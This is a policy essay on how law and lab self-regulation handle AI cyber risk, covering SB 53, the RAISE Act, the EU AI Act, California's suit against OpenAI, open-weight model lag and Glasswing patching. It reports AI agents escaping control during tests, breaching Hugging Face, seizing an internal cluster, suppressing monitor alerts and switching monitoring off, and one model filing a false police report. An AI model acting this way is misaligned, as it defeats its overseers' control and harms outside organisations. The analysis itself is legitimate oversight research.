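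Lawmakers also need simple measures to define whom a law covers, and these can be a poor guide to cyber risk. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) call training compute a coarse measure whose link to capability weakens as training becomes more efficient. For example, a lab can train an ordinary model a little further to write exploits, which barely changes the total compute used but produces a model that needs much tighter control.

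A mistake in a law affects everyone at once, including the defenders it was supposed to protect, while a lab's mistake affects mainly its own customers, who can try another lab.

### Why law might do it better

Self-imposed limits work only if the lab wants to act. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, partly because a rival might not pause. If a law made both labs pause, neither would lose customers to the other, and employees at each who argue for caution would have an easier job. A law would also apply to labs that never made a pledge.

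OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major lab to ask for changes to the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had just suffered a very public failure, so it had reason to look cooperative, but the rule it asked for would also apply to its competitors.

Officials can demand answers from AI labs that journalists and researchers can only request. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had known of only a few such cases.

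The objection that law is too slow applies most to detailed rules. A legislature could require labs to monitor every test in which a model with High cyber skills can attack other systems, but let the labs choose the monitor. OpenAI would have broken that rule in July, when it ran its test without the usual monitors. The rule would still make sense for the next model, and OpenAI could improve its monitor every week.

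However, moving a decision from a lab to a government doesn't remove commercial pressure altogether. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state that depends this much on two companies may hesitate to punish them.

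### What the current rules require on cyber risk

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Signatories to the Act's code of practice must assess four risks, including cyber offence, and report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. The European Commission can fine a developer, restrict its model or order the model off the EU market. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

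SB 53's definition of a catastrophe includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they would assess and manage such risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

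The Hugging Face breach wasn't a reportable incident under SB 53, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that this gap was partly a choice, since late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made developers' risk assessments of internally used models confidential, with only summaries going to the state. OpenAI disclosed the breach even though SB 53 didn't require it to.

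OpenAI's proposed amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the agents' takeover of a research cluster inside OpenAI or the message board they were using in May, although both were useful warnings. If a lab reports only break-ins at other companies, its reports will often come too late to prevent one.

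New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A lab that operates in both states will probably follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The president's anger could be serious for a company with government contracts, but that risk depends on who the president is and which companies he likes.

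Even the binding rules leave much of the responsibility for safety to the labs. California legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that they aimed to increase transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

### What a lab gains by writing vague promises

Under SB 53, a lab chooses what to promise in its own framework, but once it publishes the framework, the attorney general can ask a court to fine it for breaking those promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

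Suppose one lab promises not to release a model if skilled testers can get a working exploit past its filters in under 40 hours, while another promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Testers then break both labs' filters in six hours, and both labs release their models. The first lab has plainly broken its promise, but the second can argue that its monitoring and account bans made up for the weak filter, and a court would have no number to compare the result with. Although both labs took the same risk, only the first is likely to be penalized, because its rule was clearer.

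The more promises a lab makes, the more incentive it has to word them vaguely. A lab that makes ten measurable promises, with a 10% chance of missing each one in a given year, has a 65% chance of missing at least one. The fine for one violation would hardly matter to OpenAI, which probably spent several times as much on investigating the Hugging Face breach. But a court ruling that a lab had broken its safety promises could frighten customers and investors, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer a vague phrase like "as appropriate" to a deadline like "within 40 hours".

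Missing paperwork is much easier to prove than weak safeguards. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists three examples of violations: failing to publish or update a framework, failing to make required disclosures, and failing to report an incident. A lab could avoid all three and still have a weak filter.

Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain. Signatories to the EU's code are expected to define measurable levels of risk and say which they would accept, so they have less room to use a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". A lab could still choose an easy measure, but the AI Office could challenge it before anything went wrong.

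Officials can also get some of the detail without attackers seeing it. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect security or trade secrets. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. If a public promise is vague, an investigator could then compare it with the more precise internal version.

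Employees may also know about such differences, and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers. But the late amendments removed contractors from that protection, which matters especially for cyber tests because labs often hire outside firms to run them.

California has a regular chance to fix these weaknesses, because a state department must recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

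### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 had not covered the breach, and his two claims rest on older laws, one against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and one against public nuisances, which harm a whole community.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards during tests, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees that the assurances were misleading, a company could be liable for statements that no AI law required it to make.

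Vague wording gives a lab less protection here than under SB 53, because a court can find a general assurance of safety misleading even if it contains no number. But a lab worried about such a finding might publish less about its safety work, which would leave outsiders worse informed. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society, according to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

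The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta subpoenaed the company for information and says it mostly sent back public material, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and the International Business Times UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the details, nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious.

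According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts from its monitors and switch monitoring off. OpenAI depends heavily on monitoring when it uses agents internally.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since the breach, including publishing technical and independent reports. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab had identified.

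He has a point about fairness, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other companies during tests. But this is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI itself said and did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days earlier, brings claims from four campaign groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same business-practices law. It cites incidents beyond OpenAI's, such as an Anthropic model submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police.

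Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and far higher if it counted every user whom OpenAI had misled. He also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. An order to change how OpenAI works could matter most, because a judge could require specific safeguards during testing and punish OpenAI for ignoring them. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

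### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Days after the suit, OpenAI named the four organisations that would examine its internal systems. It linked the arrangement to its promise of independent assessments under the White House accord. According to ITPro, the evaluators can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can question the staff who built them. Most outside testers see only a nearly finished model. METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

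Placing independent evaluators inside AI labs could correct a weakness of both voluntary rules and law. A lab knows its own systems but has an interest in how they are judged, while a government official usually has no such interest but lacks the knowledge. An evaluator inside the lab might notice a disabled monitor before any AI agent escaped.

But OpenAI chose these evaluators and helps to decide what they see. It also gave METR free access to its models for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR used about $400,000 worth, according to the California State Senate page. METR reviewed the evidence with a model from the same family as the attackers. A small non-profit could hardly have paid for this itself. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but an evaluator that expects to need the same help next year may find it harder to be blunt.

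Evaluators can also cause problems. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to several of the summer's incidents. OpenAI used Irregular's results, along with those of other firms, to judge Astra.

California's new laws could help with both problems. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, which the governor signed together with SB 813, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. A lab could still choose its auditor, but any registered auditor would have to meet the state's standards.

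Toh and Jain would go further and have independent bodies set the levels of access to AI models. They consider labs fast but unverified, and regulators authoritative but slow and coarse. They would base these bodies on the organisation that publishes the internet's technical standards. However, companies follow internet standards because equipment that doesn't meet them can't communicate with other companies' equipment. A lab that ignored a standard for cyber access would have no such problem, and might gain customers. An independent body would therefore need a law, an insurer or a large group of customers to make labs follow its decisions.

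### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow shared codes on pollution and safety. For more than a decade, it had no compulsory outside inspections and no real penalty for members that did not follow the codes.

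*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier, and may have cared more about improving their reputation than cutting pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) accounted for differences between plants and still found that pollution from members' plants rose by about 16% relative to that of similar plants outside the program.

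The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme had cut accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

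In the summer of 2026, AI labs put strict filters on customers but left safeguards off in their own tests. This is nearly the opposite of what they would do if they guarded mainly against harm to themselves, because an escaped agent can damage the lab's own systems, while customers who misuse a model attack strangers. Reporters, rivals and government testers could all try the public filters, but almost nobody outside the labs could see the tests. Labs may therefore take the most care where others can check them, which is a reason to value evaluators' access.

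The nuclear industry did better. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how teams that included staff from other plants inspected and graded each site. The institute kept the grades from the public but showed them to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of colleagues. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, although stricter government rules probably deserve some of the credit.

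Even so, the institute sometimes needed the government's help. It had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner had done little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote bluntly to the owner's board, and the top executives left.

Some of the conditions that helped the institute also exist in AI. Only a few companies build the most capable American models, so each can watch the others, though developers abroad are outside any such group. Nuclear operators also believed that one more bad accident could close all their plants, and AI companies may be starting to share the blame for each other's failures. The Commerce Department's order affected only Anthropic, and Bonta sued only OpenAI, but the campaign groups targeted five developers together.

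A bigger difference is that AI labs compete for the same customers, and the details of a safeguard can reveal how a model works. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor safely. AI labs cooperate when the benefit is obvious, as on the proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, but none has agreed to let its rivals' engineers inspect and grade its training systems.

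Insurance may not do much to make labs careful either. The campaign groups' complaint cites a stock-market filing from November 2026 in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers can still charge a careless lab more to cover smaller incidents, such as a break-in during a test, but they can't usefully price the disasters that the labs' thresholds are meant to prevent.

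AI regulators have less direct oversight of labs than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has of nuclear plants. The Commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can close an unsafe one. The EU's AI Office can examine models and demand documents, but it has no staff stationed inside OpenAI or Anthropic. California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before he can act against a company, and he learned of the Hugging Face breach only after it happened.

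## Do restrictions hold once others know what is possible?

Filters, access checks and most AI laws act on the developer that hosts a model. They protect much less once someone else has an equally capable, unrestricted model. A rival lab can build one independently, and developers of open-weight models can catch up and let anyone download theirs. Someone can also train a copy on the restricted model's answers, or steal its weights.

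### Rivals that build it themselves

Anthropic's lead was brief. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a second model that made an exceptional jump in cyber skill that month. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. According to Digital Watch, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, because training a frontier model takes months.

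By August, four closed models on public release had completed AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", according to CAISI (2026).

A restriction still holds when a second lab develops the same capability, provided that lab restricts its model too, as OpenAI did. But public safety then depends on the least careful lab. If five labs have the capability and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing it without effective safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

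### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

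It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks such as "The Last Ones", which each model tried ten times.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

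DeepSeek's result on the simulated network doesn't fit the headline estimate well, since it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was already behind the frontier. AISI treats these longer tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long task. The short tasks are more numerous, but only eight of the 70 are at expert level. The estimate may also be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

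All the closed models in the table came out before Mythos Preview, so the estimate shows how quickly open-weight developers caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether they will match the April 2026 jump as quickly.

Open-weight models can trail the best models by fewer months without getting closer in skill. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could handle was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, a model 8 months behind could handle tasks about half as long. At the faster rate of February 2026, a doubling every 4.7 months, a model 5.5 months behind could handle tasks about 44% as long. On this rough calculation, open-weight models had not come any closer in skill, although defenders had less time before those models reached a given level.

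Later evidence comes from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make downloadable by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the network in one of ten attempts. CAISI did not estimate how many months behind it was. Kimi K3's average is close to the 16 steps AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, a model from February, which would put it about five months behind on this one test.

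Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was a far more reliable agent than GLM-5.2 over long tasks but had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set.

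The December estimate by the NCSC's Peter Haigh, four to six months, is close to AISI's figure from July.

### Copying a model from its answers

In a method called distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This requires many answers, which would explain the thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese AI companies. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of accounts doesn't show how much cyber skill the companies obtained.

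The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags so far behind in exploit writing. This is plausible because someone who copies a filtered model collects plenty of good programming but few finished exploits, so the copy would learn to program well without learning to attack well. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model whose developers copied nothing and found exploit writing hard. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training two identical small models, one on answers that include exploits and one on answers that don't, and comparing how well each attacks.

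If the distillation theory is right, filters also slow the spread of cyberattack skills to other models. The accounts of verified security professionals, who get unfiltered answers, would then be the most valuable to steal. But a thief would need a very large number of answers, and a six-person testing firm that suddenly asked for 100,000 exploits would be easy to notice.

### Stealing the weights

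A thief who copied the weights would get the model's full capabilities without the delay of the other routes or the filters on the hosted version. Public evidence about this risk is limited because companies publish little about how they protect their weights, partly for good reasons, and a spy agency that had stolen a model would probably keep quiet about it.

Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its first LLaMA model, and someone posted them online within about a week. Meta had checked the researchers' identities, but it could not control the files after handing them over. Labs now avoid that mistake by letting approved users send requests to a hosted model. They still have to keep intruders out of their own computers, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took full control of an internal research cluster.

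Theft might spread a capability less widely than an open-weight release would. A government that stole Mythos Preview could use it for espionage but would have good reason not to share it, since its own hospitals and banks run much of the same software as its targets.

### Does announcing a capability help others reach it?

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The kinds he distinguishes include data hazards, which come from specific details such as the blueprint of a bomb; idea hazards, which come from a general idea, even without the details; and attention hazards, which come from pointing people towards something already known. Bostrom also notes that merely showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can make others more likely to succeed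 in copying it.

A hypothetical criminal group considers spending $1 million on an AI system that writes exploits. The system would earn $3 million if it worked, but the group thinks it has only a 20% chance of success, so it expects to earn $0.6 million and drops the idea. Then a lab announces that its model writes exploits overnight. The group raises its estimate to 50%, expects to earn $1.5 million, and goes ahead, even though the lab has published no code.

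Something similar has happened with biological weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easily people could make them. A journalist later recovered the memo from a computer in Kabul.

Anthropic withheld most of the dangerous data about Mythos Preview's findings, but it published the general idea and described how it ran the searches. Other frontier labs probably learned little from this, because they could see the same steady improvement in public tests, and OpenAI had its own model almost ready. Smaller groups may have learned more, since they now knew which kind of project was worth their money.

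Silence would also have had drawbacks. Anthropic could hardly have given the model to some 50 organisations and reported thousands of flaws without anyone asking how it had found them. A secret programme would also not have warned other organisations, many of which, Anthropic says, responded to Project Glasswing by searching their own code with models that anyone can buy.

### Can small models repeat what Mythos Preview did?

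Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE published tests that seemed to show cheap models could do much the same work. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the faulty code to eight small models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text AI companies charge by).

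AISLE first narrowed the search by giving each model only the function that contained the flaw and telling it that the code handled data arriving over the network. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models also had hints about the type of bug to look for. Fort himself writes that the experiment did not test whether a model could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. AISLE knew where to look because Anthropic had said so publicly, so the test is partly a result of that announcement.

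The models also had trouble recognising safe code. AISLE later gave six of them the repaired version of the function, three times each. Only one correctly judged it safe every time, and three reported a flaw in every run. A model that reports a flaw in both the broken and the repaired code hasn't shown that it can tell them apart.

AISLE then built a simple program that feeds a model one file at a time and has it check its own findings. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the program scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, some 35,000 files, in 10 hours using a small OpenAI model. This did test whether a cheap model could find flaws without being told where to look. The scan produced hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE's staff examined the top 30 to 40 with stronger AI tools and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's developers confirmed. One was a memory error about 26 years old,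 whose severity was still unclear. All of this, including the benchmark tests, cost under $100.

An outside researcher, clearbluejar, repeated part of the work on about 50 files with two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that neither model's first run reported the FreeBSD flaw. The first model cited a safety check that wasn't in the code. The second identified the flaw but left it out because its confidence was too low. In repeated runs on the relevant file or finding, the first model caught the flaw 17 times out of 17 and the second kept it 11 times out of 14.

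False alarms were a bigger problem. The first model's original run reported 30 flaws, but only one was real, and it was not the one the researcher was looking for. Adding a step in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach the flagged code cut the 30 reports to five.

| Test | What the models received | Did they have to find the place? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD | One function and an explanation | No | 8 of 8 models found the flaw |
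| Fort, OpenBSD | The relevant code | No | 1 of 8 explained the 27-year-old flaw fully |
| Fort, known flaw | A file of 1,653 lines | Only within the file | 5 of 6 models found it in at least two of three runs |
| Fort, kernel scan | About 35,000 files | Yes | Several new bugs, after people and stronger AI sorted the results |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files, then repeats on one | Partly | Missed at first, found in most repeats |

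No model built a working attack in these tests. When AISLE described the main obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none of the models' answers included Mythos Preview's way around it. Some included other approaches that looked plausible, but AISLE didn't try them. This matters because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back largely for its ability to turn flaws into attacks.

The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* therefore goes too far. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a narrower and stronger case in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he rejects the common belief that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. AISLE had been finding serious flaws in widely used software since mid-2025, with models from several companies. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026) also argued that the software directing a model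 matters more than access to a restricted model, and described replicating Mythos-type findings with commercial models. AISLE sells such software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it has found confirmed bugs.

The evidence suggests that a lab can no longer keep bug-finding to itself. Anthropic's decision to let anyone search source code for bugs with Claude Fable 5.1 is consistent with this. But restricting exploit writing still made sense in the summer of 2026, because Kimi K3 could not complete any attack on ExploitBench.

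### What a head start buys

Labs that restrict a model rarely claim they can keep its skills scarce forever. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that Glasswing gave the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" until then.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had already made the general argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that the best model at any time keeps getting more expensive to build, while any fixed level of skill gets cheaper to copy. A government can limit who leads the field by watching a few huge computing centres. But to stop anyone from having a model that can hack a power grid, it would have to watch more and more people, because after a few years the same skill may run on a good gaming computer. She compares this with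 a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

Toner concludes that society should treat the time between the first such model and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect, build new defensive tools and plan how to recover from a large attack. She supports modest delays in spreading a capability because they lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly calls for adaptation as a complement to limits on the models.

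How much a lead helps depends largely on what defenders do with the time. If a fix exists on the first day and the share of systems without it halves every h months, the share still open to attack after a lead of L months is 0.5^(L/h).

| Lead over attackers | Half the systems patched every 2 months | Half patched every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% still open | 79% still open |
| 7 months | 9% | 67% |
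| 12 months | 2% | 50% |

Only the ratio of L to h matters, so patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead. Organisations can choose to install updates sooner, but the lead depends on how quickly rivals catch up, which no single lab controls.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that the fix is ready immediately. If finding, checking and repairing the flaw took three of the four months, 71% of the fast group's systems and 94% of the slow group's would still be vulnerable at the end of the lead.

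Toner names other ways the plan could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Operators of critical systems might also find it too hard to change their security practices in time.

In the comments, one of Toner's readers asks why society should adapt to ever faster progress rather than try to slow it down, and another calls the buffers unjust. Slowing frontier development would not stop others from copying a skill that already exists, but defenders would face fewer new threats at once, which would ease one of Toner's own worries. The fairness complaint is harder to answer because the first months of a head start help the organisations the lab has chosen. A small hospital gains only if one of them fixes software the hospital uses and the hospital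 then installs the update.

Fort argues that "you don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws." This is persuasive for bug-finding, which small models can partly do anyway. It is less persuasive for finished exploits, which attackers nearly always need but maintainers need only sometimes.

### How many of the flaws got fixed?

Project Glasswing, the largest test of the head-start argument so far, found flaws much faster than people fixed them. The counts differ widely because they measure different things.

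| What the count covers | Date in 2026 | Total | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 22 May | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| All flaws disclosed to open-source projects | 22 May | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| All flaws disclosed to open-source projects | 2 November | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |
| All findings, with fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger | 2 November | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |

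Anthropic published the figures for serious flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the wider count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the one for November. The last row comes from VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The 0.6% figure makes the programme look worse than it was. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the candidate count includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The ledger also seems to miss fixes. VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

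Even by the more favourable count, patching is slow. Between May and November, Anthropic disclosed about 3,500 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Patching is probably somewhat faster than this, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

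In May, Anthropic explained the low numbers partly by saying that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public. By November, that could no longer explain the older cases. Its other explanation has held up better: a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

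Checking the reports is slow too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding, and it launched a scanner that lets projects request a search and sort the results themselves. This moves work to people who are already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low in severity.

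VulnCheck also counted more than 1,600 findings that the ledger now marks as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws if Anthropic's reports were delayed too long. If that explains the duplicates, they are direct evidence that the head start was running out. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the sudden rise may also come from relabelling old entries.

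Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would produce a low number too, because defenders would have fixed dangerous flaws before attackers could use them.

Companies that searched their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, which used the public model Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they could repair their own software without going through volunteers. A lab that wants defenders to benefit from its head start should therefore pay for maintainers' time as well as for searches. Anthropic has begun to support an open-source programme that helps maintainers sort reports,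 but it promised far more of its Glasswing budget in model credits than in donations.

### What restriction still achieves after the skill has spread

Attackers who can download a capable model may still prefer a restricted one if it is cheaper or works better. The restricted models aren't cheaper. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on its simulated networks at about $85 for Opus 4.6, which is restricted, and at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are downloadable. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

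The best closed models are more reliable, finishing "The Last Ones" in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 finished once. An attacker who wants to break into one particular bank, and whose failures set off alarms, would much rather have the closed model. A criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can make up for low reliability by attacking many. If Kimi K3 succeeded against one in ten weakly defended networks, a gang that attacked 1,000 of them would get into about 100.

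Hosted models also let labs monitor what users do. Anthropic stopped the espionage group GTG-1002 because it could see what the group's accounts were doing. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close and no conversations to show the victims. As long as the best models are hosted, some attackers will keep using them and risk being caught. Labs therefore have reason to keep monitoring even after filters have lost much of their value, and to avoid filters that push honest security workers towards open-weight models, where nobody can tell them apart from attackers.

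Defenders can also use each new restricted model to find the vulnerabilities that open-weight models will find months later. Toner expects this to work only partly, and only in some cases. A bank that searches its systems with GPT-6 Cyber today will be safer from a weaker model next spring only if it has fixed the vulnerabilities it found.

### Could law do better against foreign or downloadable models?

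Law has the least power over models that foreign developers give away. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Their tests had shown that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But neither institute could order a Chinese company to change its plans, and after the release no government could recall the copies.

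The comparison with nuclear weapons is discouraging. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the world could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at great cost, because they depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Training a frontier model also has a bottleneck, because it takes a huge number of advanced chips. Export controls may therefore slow the developers who would publish the next model, but they do nothing about a model that is already online.

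Governments could regulate the companies that rent out computing power, since many people who use open-weight models don't own the hardware to run large ones. These companies could watch for attacks and close accounts, much as labs do. But they would have to inspect their customers' work, and attackers could move to a host in another country or buy their own machines. The EU can order a model off its market, which would stop European companies from selling access to it but wouldn't remove private copies.

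A ban on open-weight models would also take useful tools from defenders. AISI counts it as a benefit that users can run these models without sending data to anyone and that no provider can withdraw them. A hospital that lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight in June could have kept using a downloaded model.

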